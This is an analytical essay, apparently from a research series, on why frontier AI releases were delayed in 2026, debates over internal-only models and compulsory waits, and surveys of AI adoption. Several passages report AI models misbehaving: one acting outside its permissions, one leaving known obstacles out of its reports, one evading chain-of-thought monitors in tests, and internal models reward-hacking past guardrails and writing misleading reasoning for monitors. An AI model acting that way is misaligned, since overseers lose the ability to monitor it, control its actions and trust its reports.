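It is less clear whether GPT-6.2 fixed the problems that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the safety document that OpenAI released with the model. According to that document, GPT-6.2 Astra was about as well aligned overall as GPT-6 Astra but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Reporting was one of the two areas where OpenAI had found GPT-6.1 inadequate. Because the document compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this area. Even so, OpenAI released a model that was worse at reporting than the one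 it was already selling, although it had recently treated poor reporting as grounds for cancelling a model.

### What Anthropic delayed for six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and news outlets disagreed about what the company had delayed. Lotz (2026) reported a delay to pre-training in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Johnson (2026) opened *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* by saying that the company was pausing a release and had gained six weeks to work on safeguards.

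*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic moved "the pretraining of our next model" from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. The delay therefore applies to a model that did not yet exist. Amodei said that no actual or suspected security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

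Johnson's article also quotes a passage describing two other delays at Anthropic. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect people trying to use a model for harm. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls. Amodei gave no length for either delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story carried by Scripps News, treats the release pause and the six weeks as separate, as the essay does.

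The pre-training delay had been public for a month by then. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had put off pre-training a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. (A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) The blog's author points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But he thinks the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. His reading is reasonable, and outsiders are unlikely to get much more confirmation.

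Anthropic also described substantial steps that suggest the delay is real. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from RL, pre-training and inference, to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Moving people out of RL could slow the development of long-horizon agents for longer than six weeks, though Anthropic has not said so.

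Customers won't notice the pre-training delay until 2027, if at all. Earlier models went on sale one to seven months after the main part of their training, so a model that starts pre-training in January would probably have reached customers well into the year anyway. Anthropic may also recover some of the time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company would use the idle computing power to post-train other models, as part of a normal cycle. If it did, the next generation would arrive later, but the current one might improve faster. Agents could benefit too, because long-horizon RL is part of post-training.

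The release pause is more relevant to near-term products, but its start date is uncertain. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so either the pause began after that or it applied only to models more capable than Fable 5.2. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, a smaller version of the mandatory wait he wants Congress to impose. That rule covers Anthropic's internal use of a model and need not delay its sale.

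### What each cause added

The table separates days that customers waited from days during which a company paused training. The two can't be added together.

| Case | Main cause | Effect on customers | Time lost in training or internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Safety finding: acted outside its permissions | At least 61 days between announcement and any release | Internal pause of unknown length |
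| Claude Mythos Preview, until Fable 5 | Safety finding: cyber abilities | Up to 105 days after staff had an early version | None known |
| Fable 5 suspension | Probably a safety finding, a government dispute or both | About 18 days, unconfirmed | None known |
| GPT-5.6 | Government request | 9 to 38 days if due in June | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra, before launch | Security work and a safety finding | Several weeks' delay to parts of the release | 14 days for some runs, longer for others |
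| GPT-6 Astra, after launch | Staged release | Up to 7 days for developers | None |
| OpenAI's September pause | Safety finding, then security work | Unknown | 6 to 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unmet quality standard | 50 days until GPT-6.2, or 17 to 47 days after the planned month | None known |
| Anthropic's next model | Security and alignment work | None before 2027 | At least 42 days |
| Anthropic's release pause | Safety finding: misuse classifiers too weak | No end date on 30 November | Limited staff use of one model |

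A pause in training delays a product only if the product was waiting for that training. Suppose a model needs two more weeks of RL, and the company needs five weeks to finish its safeguards. A two-week training pause wouldn't delay the release, because the RL would still finish a week before the safeguards. If the safeguards need only three weeks, the same pause delays the release by one week. A pause delays a release by its own length minus any slack in the schedule, or not at all if the slack was longer. OpenAI hasn't published enough of Astra's schedule to calculate the slack, so the 14 days and the 6 to 11 days are upper limits on how long those pauses delayed customers' access, at least for the runs that resumed on time.

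### Whether safety now sets the pace

Releases slowed somewhat, but they should have slowed noticeably if safety work had become the main limit on new models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4. It then took 77 days to release GPT-5.6, another 56 to release GPT-6 Astra and another 75 to release GPT-6.2 Astra. The two longest gaps included a government request and a cancelled model.

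The known delays account for part of those gaps. If GPT-5.6 was due in June, the government's request accounts for 12% to 49% of the 77 days. If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October as planned, its cancellation accounts for 23% to 63% of the 75 days. On these assumptions, both gaps would have been under ten weeks without the delays. Caution greatly affected when particular models came out, but OpenAI still released three flagship models in under seven months. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is weak evidence of a trend because it relies on a single earlier gap.

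Anthropic's record is similar. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for slower progress in September, and Fable 5.2 another 48 days later. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that the company delays only what customers can't see. That is a fair criticism of any claim that Anthropic's current products have slowed, but it doesn't show that the pre-training delay is trivial. A model due to start training in November could not have been on sale that month even without the delay.

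The companies also released models with known weaknesses. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and it sometimes evaded the monitors in tests where OpenAI told it to. OpenAI took the trend seriously but judged that Astra's better behaviour in other tests, together with the extra monitoring, made release acceptable. It treated the decline much like any other product defect and did not delay the launch until it had reversed it, which suggests that safety did not strictly set the pace.

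Competition limits how long one developer's caution can delay a capability. Freedom Bunker reports that while OpenAI was preparing its replacement for GPT-6.1 and Anthropic was putting off pre-training, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports that on 4 November, 62 days after the first release of GPT-6 Astra, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a model that came within 0.6 points of Astra on one index. A single index is weak evidence that the two models are equally good at long tasks. But customers can buy a capable agent from whichever company releases one first, so they don't have to wait as long for the ability as they would for any one delayed model.

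Progress inside the companies may also have sped up while they were adding these delays. Tech Trenches cites a METR study, based on access to Anthropic from August to October, which found that ability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, a model held for six weeks falls as far behind the company's own research as one held for twelve weeks at the old rate. The gap between the best internal and public models could therefore grow even if release dates stayed roughly on schedule.

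Safety concerns may already be keeping some models from release. Freedom Bunker relays a claim by people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic that both companies have unreleased models far more capable than any they sell. The companies reportedly consider these models too dangerous for the public. The claim is anonymous and second-hand, but Anthropic's open-ended release pause is consistent with it. If it is true, the release of those models depends on safety, even though the companies keep releasing less capable ones every few weeks.

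## What researchers, staff and commentators expect of future releases

Past release times are a good guide to future ones only if developers still want to sell their best models. Some people who work on AI doubt that they will, especially once models can speed up AI research. Others expect computing costs and competition to keep developers releasing new models. Nobody can check these predictions yet.

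### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven interviewees worked at a frontier AI company (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. One question was whether organisations would deploy AI systems that significantly speed up AI research or keep them internal.

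Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer. The abstract reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for themselves. This must be a different count, since adding all six mixed answers to the ten gives only 16. A person can also expect companies to keep more of their systems internal while still selling some.

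The team sorted the answers by giving Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and asking it to choose between "internal", "public", "uncertain or conditional" and "no clear position". Field alone identified the reasons people gave, and the team did not measure whether a second person would code them the same way.

| Reason | Expected effect | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal | 12 |
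| Limited computing power | Internal | 10 |
| Security, including fear of copying | Internal | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Public | 10 |
| Government intervention | Public | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | Public | 6 |
| Value of the model in specialised fields | Public | 4 |
| Difficulty of keeping secrets | Public | 3 |

The computing argument for expecting a delay is that a company could gain more by using its chips for internal research than by serving customers. One former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries. At that rate, customers would have to pay ten times the cost of the computing for serving them to be as valuable. Others thought financial pressure would force a release, because the company must first be able to pay for the computing.

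An academic described a middle course in which a company trains a large model but sells only cheaper models distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs. The large model would then never complete a model interval.

The sample is too small and too selective to give a reliable percentage. The team invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) agreed. Ten of those 25 came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Even in a random sample of 20, ten answers of "internal" would be consistent with a true share of about 30% to 70%, and four answers of "public" would be consistent with a share of about 8% to 42%.

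The study also defined research-capable systems broadly, as those able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Coding agents that companies both sell and use in their own research arguably meet this definition already. So the prediction that such systems would be used only internally has not come true for the weakest systems that qualify, though it could still come true for much stronger ones.

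### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models*, Mills (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could safely go on sale. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates.

The sources said these models were far more powerful than any on sale and were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. RL was part of the problem, because more capable models get better at reward hacking, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. The most advanced models also sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. There was also debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use.

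An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if this hurt the company. Neither spokesperson, as Mills reports their replies, disputed that the companies have much stronger unreleased models. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios column, says that Amodei confirmed part of the reporting six days later. He confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back releases and the pre-training of its next model, but not that its staff considered any model permanently unfit for release.

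With so many sources, it is very likely that the debate is real and that both companies have better models than they sell. Public results also support this. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

The article can't show how many employees share these fears, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. It also doesn't name the models that staff consider unsafe or give the dates when they were ready, so nobody can calculate a waiting time from it.

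Employees know more about what a model can do now than about what executives will decide later. Those who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, which suggests they thought the companies might well release the models anyway. The article is good evidence that many employees think release would be unsafe, but much weaker evidence that it won't happen.

Staff can do some things that customers can't because they have larger computing budgets. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts a 36-hour research run at 31 million tokens, or about $1,250 at top list prices. A subscriber who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in the same period. Even if a company added its best internal model to that plan, subscribers couldn't give it a job of that size. A business paying by the token could, if it were willing to spend about $1,250.

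### Patel's case that the gap will grow

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argued on 2 December that the gap between internal and public models will grow by default. He expects AI to take over more and more of the work of improving AI (recursive self-improvement), which changes a company's incentives.

His first premise is that when progress speeds up, the same delay in months leaves customers further behind. Suppose customers get each model three months after staff do. If time horizons double every four months, the staff's model has a horizon about 1.7 times as long as the customers' model. If they double every two months, its horizon is about 2.8 times as long.

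The arithmetic is right, but whether progress has sped up depends on the measure. Many people drastically shortened their forecasts because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, thinks some of them overreacted.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and METR's finding concerned well-specified tasks, so the two findings could both be correct. If they are, the gap may be widening faster for well-specified programming tasks than for ordinary office work.

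Patel also expects the delay to get longer, because releasing a model takes work that internal research doesn't need. The company has to build misuse classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills that its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This extra training matters most for office agents, because a company could use long-horizon RL to make an excellent AI researcher and put off the training that would make it useful to an accountant.

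Much of the other work only has to be done once, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic can put new models into their existing agent products. Safeguards are an exception, since each more capable model may need better ones.

Public hostility could further discourage companies from releasing models. Patel thinks AI is probably a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs from end to end, though he notes that there is no sign of this in the data yet. If every new model threatened another group of workers, a company might keep its models internal to avoid a backlash.

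Patel's last premise is that the benefits of release will fall. He says companies will earn much more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling more of today's AI (quoted in AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). He cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which estimates that Anthropic accounts for about a third of all Claude usage, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that over 70% of its computing goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

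These figures show that Anthropic's use of computing has changed, but not that it is withholding models. If internal and external use need similar computing per task, customers use twice as much as staff. Customers would then account for less than 30% of Anthropic's computing and staff for less than 15%, leaving more than 55% for training and experiments. A company needs that share whether or not it sells the models it trains. The rise in internal use is stronger evidence of withholding, but staff may be using models that customers can also buy.

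### Why companies may keep releasing

Companies have to pay for this research. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, developing a leading model now costs billions of dollars. In 2025 Amodei told Big Technology, for *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, that Anthropic earned most of its revenue by selling API access to its models. In an interview with Field and colleagues, a startup founder argued that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue to do it.

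Patel says companies will eventually be able to continue their research without serving users. Investors would then have to fund years of research with little revenue, or the companies would have to earn money from their internal models in some other way. Anthropic became a listed company in November, and Tech Trenches points out that its share prospectus described lost revenue from safety measures as a risk to investors. A company with public shareholders will find it harder to stop selling its best models without explaining why.

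Competition also encourages release, but it doesn't force a company to release its best model. A company can keep its customers by selling something better than its rivals do, so if its internal model is far ahead, it can release a weaker one and keep the rest of its advantage. Holding a model back is riskier when there are more strong rivals. In May 2026 Second Thoughts described the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as the most important one, and by late November Mowshowitz was also reporting very positive reactions to Google's Gemini Neon in *AI #196*.

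Releasing a model also helps rivals catch up, because they can distil it by training their own models on its output. In *What I learned this week*, Patel guesses that copying most of what a model can do takes a trillion tokens of its output. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $25 million, far less than the billions needed to develop a leading model. A company can hide the model's chain of thought, but when an agent works on a customer's computer, the customer can still see the commands it runs and the files it changes.

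The same notes describe how customers' use can improve a model. A programmer might go back and forth with a coding agent ten times or more before accepting the result. The company behind the product can use the accepted code as a target for RL, rewarding attempts that resemble it and penalising the kinds of drafts that users rejected. This is useful for long tasks, where good examples and graders are expensive. Labs also lack expertise in most of their customers' fields, and one of Field and colleagues' participants gave this as a reason for labs to sell models instead of trying to automate everything themselves.

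Faster progress alone would widen the gap in capability between labs' internal models and their released ones, but it wouldn't make customers wait longer. Only Patel's claims that releasing a model has growing drawbacks and shrinking benefits imply longer waits.

### What a compulsory wait would change

Amodei has proposed a legal limit on how soon a new model can help build the next one. In September he had suggested that democracies might negotiate a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compared it to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thought it was only just possible.

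In his November essay, Amodei proposed US legislation based on the idea. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human involvement.

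Patel supports the wait but wants the model to be public during it. Under his amendment, a company couldn't use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to sell a model, it shouldn't trust the model to build a more powerful one. AdamYedidia finds this convincing overall but doubts that a trouble-free public release would be much evidence that a model is safe for such work. The risks also differ, because users may try to build weapons with a public model, while an internal model has access to the company's own training systems.

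Under Amodei's rule, Anthropic could have used Claude Mythos Preview for capabilities research from some point between 25 April and 25 May 2026, if the waiting period had started on 24 February, when its staff had an early version. Patel says that releasing Fable would count as releasing Mythos, so under his rule Anthropic would have had to wait until 7 September, 90 days after Fable 5 came out.

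| Interval | Amodei's wait | Wait with Patel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| From a model's first appearance to its release (model interval) | No direct change | Shorter, if the company wants the model for research |
| From a model's completion to its use in building a successor | 60 to 90 days or more | Time to release, plus at least 90 days |
| From a method's demonstration to a product (method interval) | Longer if the product depends on help from the waiting model | Longer for the same reason, unless the first model itself becomes the product sooner |

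Amodei's rule gives a company no strong reason to release a model sooner, since the waiting period runs whether or not customers have the model. Patel's rule does, because each day of delay before release also delays the model's use in developing its successor, and a model that is never sold can never be used that way. This could also tempt a company to rush its safeguards. Patel would allow time to build them, and would let companies make the public version refuse frontier AI research.

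How these rules would affect the method interval depends on what counts as a successor. In the earlier hypothetical, a company demonstrated a method with Alder, an expensive model, and sold a cheaper one called Birch. If Alder had helped train Birch, Amodei's rule might delay Birch by 60 to 90 days, or not at all if regulators treated it as a cheaper copy rather than a new frontier model. If Patel's rule covered Birch, the company would first have to sell some version of Alder for 90 days.

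Neither wait would stop research, because the company could keep using its previous model. Field and colleagues interviewed one lab researcher who assumes, for his own planning, that time horizons double every four months. If horizons grew steadily at that rate, a company under a 90-day wait would be doing its research with a model whose horizon was about 60% of its newest model's. The figure would be 71% under a 60-day wait and 92% under the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The next generation would probably arrive later, but by less than the length of the wait.

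Other parts of Amodei's plan could delay releases directly. Regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and nobody can predict how long that would take. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, so some states might add further delays.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposal regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups can't. According to Ya Libnan, he said it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The proposal covers only frontier companies, which partly addresses this objection, but much would depend on how the law defined them.

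Congress had passed neither rule by early December 2026, so Anthropic's 14-day wait was the only one of these in force. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt as safety research.

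## Usage data: from availability to wide use

ChatGPT has been open to the public since November 2022, and by late 2026 about a fifth of the world's internet users opened it in a given week. In late September 2026, about 35 million people a week used OpenAI's agents Codex or ChatGPT Work, equal to 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, even though OpenAI had put ChatGPT Work on every plan in July. Broad use can come years after a product becomes generally available, because it depends on millions of people changing how they work.

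### Counting the users of agents

OpenAI's announcements in 2026 show very fast growth from a small base.

| Date in 2026 | Active users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | Under 1 million | Codex |
| 2 June | Over 5 million | Codex |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 16 July | Over 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
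| 29 September | Over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers could use Codex from June 2025, but eight months later it still had fewer than a million weekly users, according to 董's article *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. General availability had not been enough for wide use. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that use grew more than sixfold after the company released a desktop app in February. Use jumped again after 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, launched ChatGPT Work and moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, so that people could find an agent in a program they were already using.

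The June figure of 5 million covers Codex alone, so it isn't directly comparable with the 35 million that Business Standard reported for both products. A fairer starting point is 21 July, when the two products together had 10 million users, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Agents Reach 10 Million Users After ChatGPT Work Debut*. Ten weeks later they had 3.5 times as many, which means the number doubled about every 39 days.

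Even that comparison has problems. *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), from the Chinese technology column 字母榜, pointed out that in July OpenAI did not say whether "active" meant daily or weekly, or what a person had to do to be counted. Outsiders couldn't tell how many of the new users had moved over from the old Codex app and how many were ChatGPT users who had triggered an agent feature for the first time. OpenAI also reset everyone's usage limits as the count passed each million and suspended a five-hour cap, so some of July's growth came from a promotion.

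In June, OpenAI said knowledge workers made up only about 20% of Codex users, or roughly a million people, but their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

The number of agent users may soon lose most of its meaning. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*, OpenAI plans to bring ChatGPT Work's abilities into ordinary chat, and Anthropic put Claude's chat and Cowork on one screen in September. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a presentation would then be using an agent without having chosen one. OpenAI could report hundreds of millions of agent users the following month even if almost nobody's working day had changed.

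### What spending adds

User counts also give the same weight to a person who requests one spreadsheet and a programmer who runs five agents all day. Revenue is a better guide to how much work customers hand over. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users in December and was earning about $10 billion a quarter, while Anthropic had disclosed about 40 million customers and earned $17 billion in its last quarter. Anthropic is clearly selling more, to fewer customers. Its revenue works out to about $425 per customer for the quarter, compared with about $100 for OpenAI. These averages are rough because both companies also sell to software developers who serve millions of users of their own, and the two may define a customer differently.

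Anthropic's share prospectus gives a rare hint about office work. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users of Claude's enterprise plan who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. Parekh's estimate of $1,250 for a 36-hour research run works out at about $35 an hour, so $75 would buy around two hours. The average can hide a few heavy users, and much office work is cheaper than research, but most of these people still can't be running agents for days at a time.

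Spending is growing fast among companies that already use AI. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. For every $100 a group of customers spent the year before, it now spends about $900. So far, heavy use has grown at some firms much faster than any use has spread to the rest.

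### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of the share of American businesses that use AI range from under a fifth to over three-quarters. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compared three surveys from the end of 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses of all sizes | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
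| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose employer uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose employer uses any AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the surveys' figures differ mainly because they count different units, such as firms or workers. Suppose a town has ten firms. One employs 910 people and uses AI, and the other nine employ ten people each and don't. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers are at a firm that does. American employment is similarly concentrated. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of the country's firms but employ 56% of its workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

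Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own survey by employment and gets 32%. That closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between the bureau's unweighted figure and the executives' 78%. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as how the questions were worded, how much the respondents knew, or pressure on executives to look modern (which Allen also mentions).

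Survey wording affects measured AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) explains that the Bureau now asks about use "in any business function". Allen's figures imply that just under 10% of firms answered yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 18% answered yes to the new one by December. The share of manufacturers answering yes more than doubled. Plotting both series as a single line would overstate the growth in AI use, because most of the increase comes from the change of question.

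Small businesses provide the best check, because weighting by size makes little difference when every firm is small. About one-fifth of the smallest firms reported using AI in the Census data to 9 August 2026 that Poleg, in *AI adoption by firm size*, charted. Three other surveys from the same year gave much higher figures:

- 66% in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026).
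- 74% using AI "at least occasionally" in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*.
- 86% in a Goldman Sachs survey, as reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its own training programme for entrepreneurs, who are not typical of small-business owners. An owner who occasionally asks ChatGPT to polish an email could also truthfully say yes to PYMNTS and no to the Census Bureau, which asks only about the past two weeks. The Census figure is the best of these estimates of the share of all American firms using AI, as Allen also concludes, though it may miss employees who use AI without telling their managers.

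Vendors count their own customers, and that number can grow much faster than the share of firms using AI. OpenAI had more than 2.5 million business customers in September 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), up from 1 million about eleven months earlier. The share of American firms using AI rose by only around a fifth over a similar period. These figures are compatible because OpenAI counts customers worldwide, including some that previously used a rival's product, and reports a total rather than a share of firms.

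### How fast firms are moving

The Census question has kept the same wording since November 2025, so answers since then are comparable. The share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May. By July it was about 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). This was close to firms' own predictions. The working paper reports that around the turn of the year, 22% expected to be using AI within six months.

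New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On the simplest such curve, the odds of use (the share of firms using AI divided by the share not using it) grow by a constant factor over equal periods. As the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the odds rose from 0.22 to 0.28, a factor of about 1.29. At that pace, the odds would reach 1, meaning half of firms use AI, in late 2029. Rounding alone makes this date very uncertain. It would be early 2029 if the true shares were 17.5% and 22.5%, and early 2031 if they were 18.5% and 21.5%.

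That projection covers any use of AI, even once in two weeks. Agents that work for hours are a small part of that use, and they started later. Firms that use AI also tend to use it narrowly, with 57% of them using it in three or fewer business functions. But half of workers will probably be at a firm that uses AI well before half of firms use it. Among the largest information, finance and professional services companies, adoption was already 50% to 60% last winter.

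Short-term changes in these surveys should be read with caution. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* argued that adoption had stalled. Among other evidence, it cited a tracker run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which showed daily use at work rising from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later. Allen used the same researchers' data but compared November with November, and found that daily use had risen by about a third, to 12%. The two articles may have used slightly different groups of people as the base. Even so, a series that can show either stagnation or rapid growth, depending on the months compared, is too noisy to establish whether adoption has slowed.

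### More use, little more output

Firms can use a technology widely without becoming much more productive. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. The Japanese technology site @IT reports that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% said it had had no effect on their productivity over the past three years. The average gain was about 0.3%. Klement, in *High hopes*, suggests that people interpret the result according to their existing views. An optimist sees adoption rising from 61% to 71% of British firms in under a year, while a sceptic sees almost no productivity gain in three years.

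The survey is good evidence about chatbots but weak evidence about long-running agents. The most common use it recorded was generating text, and it ended in January 2026, the month Anthropic launched Cowork and half a year before ChatGPT Work launched.

*The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. In its 2025 survey, McKinsey used "scaling" to mean extending an agent's use in at least one business function. A company could meet that definition with one helpdesk agent, so the 40% doesn't show that agents do much of the work at these firms.

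The clearest evidence of a gap between activity and results comes from programming, where agents have been used longest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

Arithmetic can account for numbers like these. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work that goes into a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with users. A 180% increase means coding takes 1/2.8 of the time it used to. The whole release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the original time, so a team can put out 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the gain would be only 56%, and the team would have to speed up the other work to go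 beyond that. This calculation doesn't explain the downloads, which depend on whether people want more software.

Anthropic's figures show a similar pattern. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, its engineers each contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, a factor of less than five. Revenue depends far more on demand and prices than on how much code anyone writes, and these figures come from a company describing itself to investors rather than from a controlled study. Still, it would be hard to argue from them that the value of the engineers' work also rose 45-fold.

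Small-business owners are more enthusiastic. In the PYMNTS survey, 44% called AI's financial effect positive and 27% had seen none. Frequent users were also more likely to have grown, though PYMNTS cautions that this doesn't show AI caused the growth. Thriving firms may have more money and appetite for new tools. Princeton Info's *Census Bureau* cites a Federal Reserve finding that 71% of small businesses using AI reported higher productivity, which seems inconsistent with the 89% of executives who saw no effect. The gap probably exists partly because an owner who saves an hour on invoices will report a benefit, while an executive asked about a whole company's productivity won't notice that hour.

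### How long earlier technologies took

Economists' best-known figure for how long technology takes to spread comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. Countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. This average is easy to misuse when estimating how long AI training methods take to reach wide use.

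Comin and Hobijn estimated how long a technology took to arrive in a country, not how long most people there took to start using it. For agents, the arrival lag has almost disappeared. OpenAI's Dots reached Europe within about three months of their American launch. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that arrival lags in rich and poor countries had converged over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they used each technology had widened. That finding is the more useful precedent for agents, because a technology's quick arrival everywhere has not guaranteed that everyone uses it much.

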